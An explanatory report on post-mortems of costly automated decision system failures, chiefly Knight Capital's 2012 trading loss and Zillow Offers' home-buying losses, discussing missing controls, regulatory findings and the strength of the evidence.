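# Post-mortems of automated decision systems that lost firms large sums

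## What is an automated decision system, and what can a post-mortem of one establish?

An automated decision system is software whose output commits a firm's money or goods, either directly or after a human step that rarely changes it. Brokers use such systems to route orders to stock exchanges, property companies to price houses, and manufacturers to decide how many parts to buy. A fault in one can cost a firm a great deal before anyone stops it. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of faulty trading on August 1, 2012, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Losses this large usually lead to an inquiry, and outsiders learn most of what they know about how the systems failed from these inquiries.

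The human step belongs in the definition because a person's approval does not always amount to a decision. At one extreme, a model at the fund manager AXA Rosenberg made investment decisions "largely without human interaction", according to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). At other firms, staff can override the system, meaning they change its output before the firm acts on it, and how often they do so is what matters. Citigroup's London trading arm is a borderline case. In May 2022 a trader there typed a sale into the wrong field, dismissed a box of 711 warnings and confirmed the order, according to the final notice from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024). The trader made the mistake, but for the next 14 minutes an algorithm chose how many shares to sell and when, which is enough to bring the case within the definition.

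Some systems only execute orders. They set the quantity, place and timing of trades but do not assess whether a trade is wise, so their errors tend to appear within seconds as unwanted trades. Knight's router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Citigroup's algorithm divided a large sale according to how many shares usually trade at each time of day.

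Other systems set prices. Zillow Offers, a service of the US property website Zillow, bought houses and resold them. A sensible offer depended on a forecast of the house's resale price months later, after repairs, and the firm could not be sure it had paid too much until it resold the house.

Forecasting systems estimate future demand, and firms order stock to match. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, bought components and signed purchase commitments based on demand forecasts. Investment models similarly guide which shares a firm buys. At AXA Rosenberg, one component scored companies on earnings and valuation, another estimated risks, and a third balanced the scores against the risks and recommended a portfolio.

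### The questions a post-mortem answers

A post-mortem is an inquiry into the causes of a loss and what should change. A full one answers four questions: what happened, why the firm did not prevent it, why the firm did not stop it sooner, and who was responsible. The SEC answered all four in the Knight order. It traced 212 customer orders through the router, listed the missing checks on new code, described how staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading, and held that the firm, the only respondent, had breached a rule on market access.

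A post-mortem's answers do not all deserve the same confidence. Investigators can establish what happened from logs and time stamps. How confident they can be about prevention depends on the details of the missing control, because that question concerns events that never took place. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the total value of an order would have averted the Citigroup incident. Software enforces a hard limit by refusing the next action. Citigroup's New York desk already had one, set at $4 billion, and a working limit anywhere near that level would have refused the mistaken London order, which came to $444 billion. The SEC was less definite about Knight, saying that a second technician checking the installation "could have identified that a server had been missed". The technician might still have overlooked it, and an investigator who already knows which server to look at is exposed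 to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable once its outcome is known.

### A rough model of the loss

A simple formula helps in comparing cases that otherwise look unlike each other:

*Loss ≈ (decisions per hour × average loss per decision × hours until stopped) + commitments that cannot be cancelled + cost of unwinding*

In a fast failure, the rate of decisions matters most. Knight's router made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or more than 5 million an hour, so an average cost of about $115 a trade, including unwinding, was enough to lose $460 million. A slow failure becomes expensive because it lasts so long. AXA Rosenberg's coding error went live in April 2007 and stayed in some portfolios until early November 2009, and losses of roughly $7 million a month added up to $216.8 million across 608 client portfolios.

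The last two terms cover what a firm still owes after it has switched the system off. When Zillow Group (2021) announced on November 2, 2021 that it would close Zillow Offers, it expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million that quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. After its 45 minutes of trading, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and was short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Its loss depended on the prices at which it could close these positions. The SEC's order gives only a total of $460 million, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the trades and how much from closing the positions.

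The formula treats the average loss per decision as a constant, but it rarely is. In 37 stocks, Knight's own trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10 percent. The firm was pushing prices against itself, so its later orders probably cost more than its first ones. The formula is still useful for estimating orders of magnitude and for seeing where a control would act. Change control, the procedure for checking new code, models or settings before and after they go live, makes a run of bad decisions less likely to start. A hard limit caps how far the run can go. A stop procedure, a written rule on who may disconnect a system, when and how, reduces the hours it runs. An alert stops a run only if a person acts on it. At Citigroup, 284 alerts reached a monitoring screen within six seconds, but the order ran until the trader noticed the error unaided.

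### Write-downs

A trading firm's loss is the total after it has closed the unwanted positions. Firms that hold houses or components report their losses through a write-down, an accounting charge that lowers the recorded value of inventory to what the firm now expects to get for it. For example, if a company pays $300,000 for a house and later expects to sell it for $280,000, it records a $20,000 loss immediately, before selling the house. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow wrote down about $304 million on homes it had bought for more than it then expected to sell them for.

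A write-down is an estimate, and firms revise it. In April 2001 Cisco (2001) told investors to expect a charge of about $2.5 billion for excess inventory. It booked $2.25 billion, then reversed $187 million of that in its annual report for that fiscal year. Most of the reduction came from settling purchase commitments with suppliers for $129 million less than the $329 million it had set aside. By late July 2001 Cisco had scrapped $105 million of the inventory, and $1.68 billion of the reserve was still unused.

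The date of a write-down can also mislead, because it marks when the firm accepted that the stock was worth less, which may be long after the purchases. The amount does not measure the software's error either. Every manufacturer misjudges some of its stock (Cisco had set aside $339 million for inventory in the previous, very good year), and demand can collapse in a way that no forecaster, human or automated, would have predicted.

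### What each kind of document can support

The most detailed accounts of trading failures are regulators' settlement orders. Investigators can obtain material that no outsider sees. For example, the SEC counted 97 automated e-mails that reached Knight staff before the market opened, and it quoted what a senior official at AXA Rosenberg told his board. Such orders are usually the best evidence available on chronology and figures.

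These findings are still weaker than a court's judgment. Knight and AXA Rosenberg both settled "without admitting or denying the findings", and no witness faced cross-examination. The SEC also adjudicates its own administrative proceedings, so the agency that brought the case issued the findings. The SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) acknowledges that by settling, the agency gets a faster and more certain result but gives up the chance to prove its case.

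A firm's silence after such an order is weak evidence that it accepts the findings. From 1972 until May 2026, the SEC would settle a case involving a sanction only if the other side promised not to deny the allegations in public, although the firm could still contest them in lawsuits to which the SEC was not a party. The agency has now dropped that condition and will not enforce the old promises. The CFTC (2026), which regulates US derivatives markets, rescinded a similar policy in June. Firms that settle from now on can dispute the findings openly, so their silence will be somewhat stronger evidence that they accept them.

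British practice differs a little. The FCA (2024) announced that Citigroup "did not dispute" its findings and received a 30 percent discount on its fine. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, records the same discount on a second fine. Agreeing saved the bank about £26 million in all, which is a reason to treat its agreement with some caution. But the two regulators' published accounts match almost minute by minute, and the PRA also drew on an outside expert whom it had required to reconstruct the events. The Citigroup chronology is probably the best supported of any case here.

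Regulators' press releases are less precise than their orders about what caused a loss. In the AXA Rosenberg order, the SEC attributed $216.8 million of losses to the coding error. Seven months later, announcing charges against the firm's co-founder, the SEC (2011) wrote that clients did not learn of the error until April 2010, "causing them $217 million in losses". This wording implies that the late disclosure caused the whole loss, but much of it must have arisen before anyone at the firm had found the error.

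Company filings and announcements are good evidence for amounts and dates, since a listed firm that misstates them to investors risks legal action, though quarterly figures such as Zillow's are unaudited. The accompanying explanations deserve much less trust, because management chooses them and no outsider tests them. Cisco blamed a "significant and unexpected drop in customer demand", and Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. These explanations may be true, but they both place the cause outside the company.

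An investor's complaint has the opposite bias, because the plaintiffs' lawyers choose the facts that help their case. It sets out what they say they could prove, but many such suits settle before trial, which leaves the allegations unproven. Insurance Journal (2011), for example, reported a $65 million settlement between AXA Rosenberg and its investors, on top of what the SEC had obtained.

Procedural rulings are easy to mistake for findings of fact. When a US judge refuses to dismiss a complaint, the judge has assumed the alleged facts are true and asked whether they would amount to a violation. A judge who certifies a class decides that many investors may sue together. Neither ruling establishes what the software did or what managers knew.

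A firm's own staff are best placed to explain a failure because they have the code, the logs and their colleagues at hand, but firms seldom publish their reports. AXA Rosenberg ran an internal investigation from late December 2009 to mid-March 2010, and outsiders know of it chiefly because the SEC mentioned it. The Prudential Regulation Authority summarized Citigroup's internal review of an earlier trading error, from 2018. In that review, the bank listed functions its systems should have had. Extracts like these are valuable, particularly where a firm criticizes itself, but the firm set the scope of the work and the regulator chose which parts to disclose.

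Journalists usually report on these failures before regulators do. Bloomberg reported on a researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma in 2023, and the SEC's order against the firm followed in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025). Early reports can also get the mechanism wrong. In June 2022, reports said that a Citigroup trader had typed an extra zero, costing the firm more than $50 million, and Caproasia's *UK regulators fine Citigroup 79 million for European fat finger equity trade* (2024) repeats that account. The FCA later found that the trader had typed the intended number, 58 million, into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars, and the loss was $48 million. A firm that relied on the early reports and guarded against extra zeros would not have prevented this error.

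### The main cases

The sums below are not strictly comparable. Some are trading losses, some are write-downs, and at the two fund managers the losses fell first on clients. Each sum is the loss in a case involving an automated system, and the system itself may have caused only part of it.

| Case | Year | What the system decided | Size of loss | Time until stopped | Best document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
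| Cisco | 2001 | How much stock to order, through demand forecasts | $2.25 billion write-down, later cut by $187 million | Start undated; charge announced April 16, 2001 | Cisco annual report |
| AXA Rosenberg | 2007–2009 | Which shares client portfolios held | $216.8 million | 29 to 31 months | SEC order, 2011 |
| Knight Capital | 2012 | How many orders to send to which exchanges | More than $460 million | About 45 minutes | SEC order, 2013 |
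| Zillow Offers | 2021 | What to offer for houses | $304 million write-down, with $240–265 million more expected | About four months from the start of the quarter to the closure announcement | Zillow Group results announcement |
| Citigroup | 2022 | When to sell shares, and in what amounts | $48 million | About 14 minutes | FCA and Prudential Regulation Authority final notices |
| Two Sigma | 2025 (order) | Which investments its funds made | $165 million repaid to funds and accounts | Four years after staff noticed the flaw, the SEC alleged | SEC order of January 2025, as reported by Bloomberg Law |

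## How did Knight Capital lose $460 million in 45 minutes?

Knight Capital was one of the largest stock brokers in the United States. In 2011 and 2012 it handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, for itself and for customers, and its order router, SMARS, alone accounted for at least 1 percent. On the morning of August 1, 2012, one of the eight servers running SMARS still held an old function whose share counter no longer worked, so the server kept sending large numbers of orders after customers' orders were complete. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it.

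The next day Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, called the cause "a bug, but a large bug", according to Bloomberg's *Knight has 'all hands on deck' after $440 million bug* (2012). The problem came from old code that Knight had left in place for years and then failed to replace on one server. The new software worked correctly on every server that had it. Nothing between the router and the exchanges could block the orders that the old code produced.

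### A retired function with a broken counter

SMARS, Knight's order router, split a customer's parent order into smaller child orders because one exchange might not have enough shares on offer at a good price. To buy 1,000 shares, it might try to buy 300 on one exchange and 200 on another, and continue until the executions added up to 1,000. A counter had to keep the running total, because without it the router had no signal to stop.

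SMARS once had a function called Power Peg, which used a counter of this kind. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other software could still call it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier step in the router's sequence so that another application could use it, which disabled the counter within Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg, so according to the SEC the fault remained, unnoticed and harmless, for seven years.

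In the summer of 2012, Knight was preparing for the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for orders from individual investors that was due to start on August 1. Knight had a commercial reason to be ready on the first day. Gandel (2012) reported in *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* that the exchange intended the program partly to take business from Knight. The SEC approved the program on July 3, leaving only four weeks to prepare, but it made no finding that the deadline caused the mistakes that followed.

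Knight wrote new code for SMARS that was supposed to replace Power Peg. Its programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had formerly switched Power Peg on. A "yes" sent the order to the new function on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code. The change was therefore safe only if every server received the new code. The old code would probably have ignored a new flag, but the SEC did not include using one among the measures it thought Knight should have taken.

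### Seven servers out of eight

Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time on successive days. Engineers often release software in stages so that a fault shows up on a few machines before it reaches the rest. A technician missed the eighth server. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but the SMARS group had none, and nobody required a second technician to check the work.

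The first symptoms appeared at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when an internal system began sending e-mails that named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled." The e-mails began as SMARS processed eligible orders that some customers had sent for pre-market trading. Knight staff received 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the opening either.

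The SEC considered the e-mails a missed opportunity, which is a fair criticism of how Knight monitored its systems. But a person who opened one might not have understood it. The word "disabled" could have suggested that an obsolete function was safely off. The clue was that Power Peg, a function Knight had retired nine years earlier, was generating messages at all, and only someone who remembered it would have noticed.

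### From 9:30 to 10:15

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. With no working counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders even as it received executions. Another part of Knight's order system registered that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

In total, 212 parent orders produced 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is about 18,900 executions and 1.9 million shares per parent order, though the SEC described the parent orders as small retail orders. The average execution was for about 100 shares, so a control that checked the size of each child order separately would have missed the error, which was visible only in the total.

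Outsiders could see the surge in trading almost at once. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reported a New York Times analysis of the exchange's trading volume, which found that volume in all stocks was 12 percent above the recent average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third. Volume peaked at 9:58, when it was six times greater than usual, then fell sharply and was close to normal at 10:15. Duncan Niederauer, the exchange's chief executive, said the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell.

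Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while SMARS remained connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, although undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to most software faults. Customers' orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those seven servers, so they began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

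The SEC did not say when Knight's staff removed the code or what they believed when they did it, so it is impossible to tell whether the removal caused the peak at 9:58. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a blog post on the case, argues that the SEC's order compared Knight's conduct with the rules, as a regulator should, but left out how people at the firm made sense of events as they happened. This criticism matters most for the removal of the code, which was probably the costliest human decision of the morning and which the public record does not explain.

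### How the trades became a loss

When the orders stopped, Knight held unwanted positions with a gross value of $6.65 billion. The shares it had bought nearly balanced those it had sold short (sold without owning), so a rise or fall in the whole market would have cost it relatively little. But it was badly exposed to price changes in individual stocks, including changes its own orders had caused.

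Popper (2012) reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that the losses seemed to arise when Knight sold overvalued shares back into the market at lower prices. This can explain only the losses on shares Knight had bought. On its short positions, Knight would have lost money by selling at prices that its own orders had pushed down and buying back at higher ones.

The exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and funds but cancelled trades in only six, according to the trading magazine The Trade. Knight therefore had to close nearly all its positions through further trades, and Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that Goldman Sachs had agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount. Knight put its pre-tax loss at about $440 million in an August 2 statement, reprinted in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch*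 (2012). It later raised the figure to $457.6 million in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2012. The SEC put the loss at more than $460 million.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. This average is useful for estimating the cost of delay, but Knight did not lose the money at a steady rate. Much of the loss became final only as the firm closed its positions, at an overall cost of about 7 cents per dollar of gross position.

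Knight had earned $187 million before tax in 2011 and ended that year with $1.46 billion of shareholders' equity, so the loss equaled almost two and a half times those earnings and nearly a third of its equity. The firm survived because a group of investors put in $400 million, as reported in the Associated Press's *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012).

### Controls that could not refuse an order

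Knight had controls to catch erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling orders internally, but all of them came before SMARS. The 212 parent orders were ordinary and passed these controls, and the error arose afterwards. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. Such a comparison would have exposed a 500-share order that had already produced 5,000 shares of trades.

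One price control did apply to child orders as well as parent orders. Knight capped their limit prices at 9.5 percent beyond the best market price when SMARS received the parent order. If the best offer for a stock was $20.00, SMARS could pay up to $21.90. The cap did not limit the number of orders at prices within that range. It also did not cover orders that Knight received before the opening and meant for the opening auction, which included all 212 parent orders.

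The unwanted trades accumulated in an internal account that Knight called the 33 Account. Among other things, this account temporarily held executions that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order, so a sudden rise in its balance was a direct sign of the fault. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account's gross position. On August 1 the position grew to more than 3,000 times that limit, because the limit was not connected to any software that could block orders. Knight knew how to build such a connection. According to an SEC footnote, certain strategies of one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

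Senior staff noticed the 33 Account filling up at the opening. They were watching PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring risk, which showed positions only after trades were made. PMON did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them by heart, and it did not send automatic alerts. It also lagged and gave inaccurate figures at busy times, including that morning. Even someone who recognized that a limit had been breached could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from, because the account mixed positions from several sources.

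Finally, Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS, its router, if it behaved abnormally, and its technology staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The SEC did not establish whether the staff had a single command that would have cut the connection. Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that such a "kill switch" was normal and that even a minute or two of delay would have surprised them.

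### When each control would have acted

The missing controls would have taken effect anywhere from seven years before the loss to several minutes into it. The dollar figures in the table are rough estimates that assume the firm lost money at a constant rate over the 45 minutes.

| Missing control | When it would have acted | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retest of Power Peg after the counter moved | 2005 | Reveals the broken counter and gives Knight a reason to repair or delete the function |
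| Second technician checking the installation | July 27 to August 1, 2012 | Prevents the loss, if the technician notices the missed server |
| E-mails treated as alerts | 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. on August 1 | Prevents the loss, if someone traces the cause in time |
| Comparison of orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it | First seconds after 9:30 | Holds the loss to a small number of surplus trades |
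| Hard limit on the firm's total positions | Within minutes, depending on the level | Holds the loss to about $70 million, if orders stop at $1 billion of unwanted positions |
| PMON with limits on screen and automated alerts | First minute or so | Saves nothing unless a person acts |
| Stop procedure | As soon as staff apply it | Holds the loss to about $50 million at 9:35, or $100 million at 9:40 |

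The estimates are probably too high, because trading volume was lower in the first few minutes than later and Knight had not yet moved prices as far. The $1 billion limit is only an illustration. The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, and at that rate the 33 Account would have passed its own $2 million limit in less than a second. But a firm-wide limit has to leave room for normal business. At the end of 2011, Knight owned about $2.1 billion of securities apart from its reverse-mortgage loans, and a limit close to that level would have interrupted legitimate trading.

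Comparing the router's orders with its instructions looks like the most valuable of these controls, because it would have worked whatever the cause of the surplus orders. Nobody would have had to foresee that Power Peg would be reactivated, read an e-mail correctly or decide quickly under pressure. The case for retesting Power Peg in 2005 is weaker than it looks in hindsight, because few firms would test a function they had not used for two years, and deleting it in 2003 would have been simpler.

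*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to automated markets. Perrow held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave people little time to intervene, and that extra safety features can make matters worse by adding complexity. The removal of the good code fits this theory well, since an ordinary repair triggered the fault it was meant to fix. The rest of the case fits less well, because counting shares in and shares out is a simple control that Knight could have had despite the speed and complexity of markets.

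Min and Borch's evidence on kill switches gives reason for caution about relying on people to stop a system. Their study drew on 189 interviews with market participants, and kill switches were standard at the trading firms. One of these firms, Tyler Capital in London, was particularly careful about reliability and had a written procedure for incidents. When a ship's anchor cut the two cables it used for high-speed monitoring of its trading in February 2017, its staff took almost 30 minutes to activate the switch. Trading was running normally, and Min and Borch thought most firms would react much faster to a critical failure. Still, at Knight's average rate, a firm would have lost about $305 million in 30 minutes.

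### The market access rule

US law already required some of these controls. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule covers any broker that can trade directly on an exchange. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC release that introduced the rule, expressed particular concern about brokers that let customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks, but it applied the rule to brokers' own trading too.

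The same release gives an example close to Knight's failure. A faulty algorithm that sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes. Less than two years later, Knight's router averaged almost 1,500 executions a second for 45 minutes.

Two requirements in the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* match gaps at Knight almost exactly. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that would exceed a pre-set capital threshold for the whole firm, and these must work "by rejecting orders", which PMON could not do. A broker must also have controls to reject erroneous orders, including those "that indicate duplicative orders", and SMARS had no adequate control of this kind. The rule also requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year and its chief executive to certify that they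 comply.

The rule does not specifically mention installing code, leaving old code on servers or deciding when to disconnect. The SEC derived these duties from a general requirement that controls be "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, pointed out that the agency had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so the Knight order was the best available evidence of what it required. The firm also thought several findings resembled a separate regulation on trading technology, which the SEC had proposed in March 2013 but not yet adopted.

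Knight's lawyers could therefore have argued that nobody reading the rule in 2011 would have thought it required a second technician. They would have had a much harder time defending the lack of a control against duplicate orders, because the rule names that control. Knight settled for $12 million in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule remains in force, and examiners still check for compliance. ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* summarizes the current expectations in the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA expects firms to have pre-trade financial limits that suit their business and to document any adjustments to those limits during the day.

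### How Knight's review missed the router

Knight reviewed its controls several times. Its compliance department began before the July 2011 deadline by talking to business and technology staff, and the participants concluded that the firm complied. But they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended, which could not reveal missing controls. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or noticed that PMON could not block an order.

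Later reviews had the same gap. In August 2011 Knight adopted written procedures for checking its compliance, but staff disagreed about whether some of these procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only list them. The procedure that was supposed to test whether the controls were reasonable did not cover firm-wide capital thresholds or duplicate orders, both of which the rule specified.

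Reviewers also spent much of their time correcting the firm's written description of its own systems. The September 2011 version left out the Electronic Trading Group, a significant source of Knight's orders. The revised January 2012 draft still lacked the Lead Market Making desk, which Knight added only in July 2012, a few weeks before the loss. When the SEC announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, the head of its market abuse unit, argued that brokers should ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". If Knight had answered that question for its SMARS router at any time in 2011 or early 2012, it would have had months to add a check on the router's output.

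### The test data of October 2011

Knight had already had a warning in an earlier error at its Lead Market Making desk. One weekend in October 2011, the firm used test data to rehearse disaster recovery. The desk mistakenly kept using the data afterward, and on Monday morning its system automatically offered to trade real shares at prices based on it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, about a sixtieth of what it would lose the following August.

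Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after receiving an execution, and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. These repairs were reasonable, and the change to quoting was the kind of hard limit that SMARS needed, but Knight applied it to only one system. According to the SEC, the firm did not consider whether it could prevent erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause.

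The October loss was a precursor because the two failures shared a cause. In each, a system traded on something that should no longer have been in use, first test data and then retired code, and Knight had no general control to catch the resulting orders. The connection was harder to see at the time because the incidents involved different software and different mistakes. Someone investigating the October loss would have had no particular reason to look for Power Peg. But they did have reason to ask what would have stopped the quotes if the market-making system had failed in some other way, and that question leads to the missing firm-wide limit.

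### The chief executive's certificate

In March 2012, five months after the test-data loss, Joyce signed the annual certificate that the rule requires. It was supposed to certify that Knight's controls and procedures complied with the rule, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply. The SEC found the certificate defective, because a firm can have a process for reaching compliance without having reached it.

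The agency accepted that the wording was a drafting error that Joyce had not noticed. He believed he was certifying full compliance. Eight senior employees, who also believed that the firm complied, had signed supporting certificates with a similar error. Joyce knew when he signed that staff were still revising the written description of the controls.

The wrong word in the certificate did not affect what happened on August 1. Even with the correct wording, Joyce would have certified something untrue in good faith, and SMARS would still have had no check on its output. The certificate could have helped only if having to sign it had led Joyce, or any of the eight, to ask for evidence that a limit would stop an order. The reviews behind the certificate had confirmed that Knight's existing controls worked, and PMON did work as the display Knight had designed it to be.

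## Why did Zillow's home-buying business fail, and how far was the algorithm at fault?

Zillow Offers failed mainly because it paid more for thousands of houses than it could resell them for. Unlike the orders Knight's router sent, these purchases were intentional, and neither Zillow nor the investors who later sued it blamed a coding error. Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. The investors allege that managers overrode the pricing algorithm, adding up to 7 percent to its prices to win more houses.

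No court has decided who is right. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2024), which allowed investors to sue as a class, has the clearest summary of the allegations, but the judge took that summary from the investors' complaint. *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit over failed home-flipping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Zillow agreed to the settlement in October 2026. Unless the court rejects it, no trial will test the evidence.

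### How an instant buyer earns money

An instant buyer, or iBuyer, makes a cash offer for a house within hours, buys it, renovates it and puts it back on the market. The owner avoids months of viewings and uncertainty. In return, the iBuyer charges a fee and usually pays a little less than the house would sell for in an ordinary sale.

The firm calculates its offer by working backward from the expected resale price. Suppose it expects to sell a house for $420,000 in four months. It sets aside $10,000 for repairs and $25,000 for interest, taxes, insurance and selling costs, and it wants a profit of $5,000. That leaves $380,000 for the owner after the fee. If the house then sells for 2 percent less than forecast, the firm receives $8,400 less and loses $3,400.

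These figures are invented, but real margins are also thin. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found that iBuyers resold houses for about 5 percent more than they had paid, before costs. Much of this margin came from buying at 3.6 percent below the price of comparable houses, which cost the average seller about $9,000. Zillow Group (2026) told the US Supreme Court that it had chosen growth over a large profit on each house, because sellers would otherwise have gone elsewhere for a better deal.

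The firm needs to estimate both what a house is worth today and what it will sell for after the renovation. Zillow's "Zestimate" algorithm calculates the current value of houses on its website. Barton said Zillow had to forecast prices three to six months ahead.

A firm can value a house correctly today and still overpay if it overestimates how fast prices will rise. A house worth $400,000 now will be worth about $424,500 in four months if prices rise by 1.5 percent a month, but only about $408,100 if they rise by 0.5 percent a month. The difference is roughly 4 percent of the current value, enough to use up most of a 5 percent margin even though prices never fell.

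Forecasts also take longer to check. A firm can soon compare an estimate of a house's current value with sales of similar houses nearby, but it has to wait for the resale to check a forecast. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers resold about half of their houses within three months and three-quarters within six. A firm that is expanding quickly can therefore buy thousands of houses before it has resold enough to discover a mistake.

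### From launch to closure, 2018 to 2021

Zillow launched its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, in April 2018. It told investors that its experience valuing houses by algorithm gave it an advantage, and it aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month. By early 2021 it was well short of that target and, according to the investors' complaint, falling further behind its competitors.

Zillow's purchases then rose from 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021 to 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. The third-quarter total averaged more than 3,200 a month, nearly two-thirds of the target. But Zillow sold only 3,032 homes that quarter, so its stock grew by 6,648. At around $400,000 each, those extra homes would have tied up about $2.7 billion.

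On August 5, Zillow told investors that better pricing models and strong demand from sellers had driven the growth in purchases. On October 18, it announced that it would stop buying homes for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later, the investment bank KeyBanc reported that 66 percent of the homes Zillow had on sale were listed for less than it had paid. Bloomberg then reported that the company wanted to sell about 7,000 homes to investment firms for roughly $2.8 billion. On November 2, Barton announced that Zillow Offers would close.

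The $304 million write-down announced at the same time comes to about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter, or nearly 8 percent of the price of a $400,000 house. Zillow said it had overpaid by 5 to 7 percent on average. The write-down is probably slightly more than that because it also allows for the cost of selling. Zillow expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million, almost half of the combined total.

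Zillow's annual report for 2021 gives a pre-tax loss of $881 million for the Homes segment, which consisted almost entirely of Zillow Offers. This figure includes staff, marketing and interest costs as well as losses on houses, and some of it was unrelated to the summer's overpayments. Zillow Group's third-quarter results imply that the segment lost about $118 million in the first half of 2021, when house prices were rising fast. It lost about the same amount in the third quarter alone, excluding the write-down. Accurate pricing would have prevented the write-down, but Zillow Offers would still have lost money that year.

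### An invented example of adverse selection

Even when its estimates are right on average, an iBuyer also faces adverse selection, the tendency of better-informed sellers to accept mainly the offers that are too generous. Owners know about the damp basement, the noisy neighbor or the unusually good view, and they can compare the offer with a rival's or ask an estate agent.

Imagine 100 houses, each worth $400,000. The algorithm makes offers that are 5 percent too high on half of them and 5 percent too low on the other half, so its average error is zero. If all the owners know what their houses are worth, only those with high offers accept. The firm buys 50 houses and overpays by 5 percent on every one.

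Now suppose managers add 7 percent to every offer through an overlay, which is an override applied as a standing rule. The low offers rise to slightly more than the houses are worth, so every owner accepts.

| | Algorithm alone | With a 7 percent overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Offer on the 50 overvalued houses | $420,000, accepted | $449,400, accepted |
| Offer on the 50 undervalued houses | $380,000, refused | $406,600, accepted |
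| Houses bought | 50 | 100 |
| Average overpayment | 5 percent | 7 percent |
| Total overpayment | $1.0 million | $2.8 million |

The average overpayment rises by only two percentage points, because the overlay also leads the firm to buy houses that the algorithm had undervalued. But the firm buys twice as many houses, and its total loss almost triples. A manager who watched only the number of purchases might conclude that the pricing had improved.

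Owners in the example know more than real owners do and won't take a lower price for a faster sale. Suppose instead that all of them would accept 3.6 percent less than their house is worth, the average discount that Buchak and colleagues measured, and that the firm lowers every offer by that much. Owners refuse the low offers, which are now more than 8 percent below value, and accept the high ones, so the firm pays about 1.2 percent more than the houses are worth instead of getting the discount it planned.

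Buchak and colleagues found signs of this pattern in real sales. House characteristics, location and date explained over 80 percent of the variation in price among iBuyers' deals, compared with 68 percent for other sales, so some of what ordinary buyers pay for is hard to put into a formula. iBuyers avoided the quarter of houses that were hardest to price this way and earned their lowest returns on the difficult houses they did buy.

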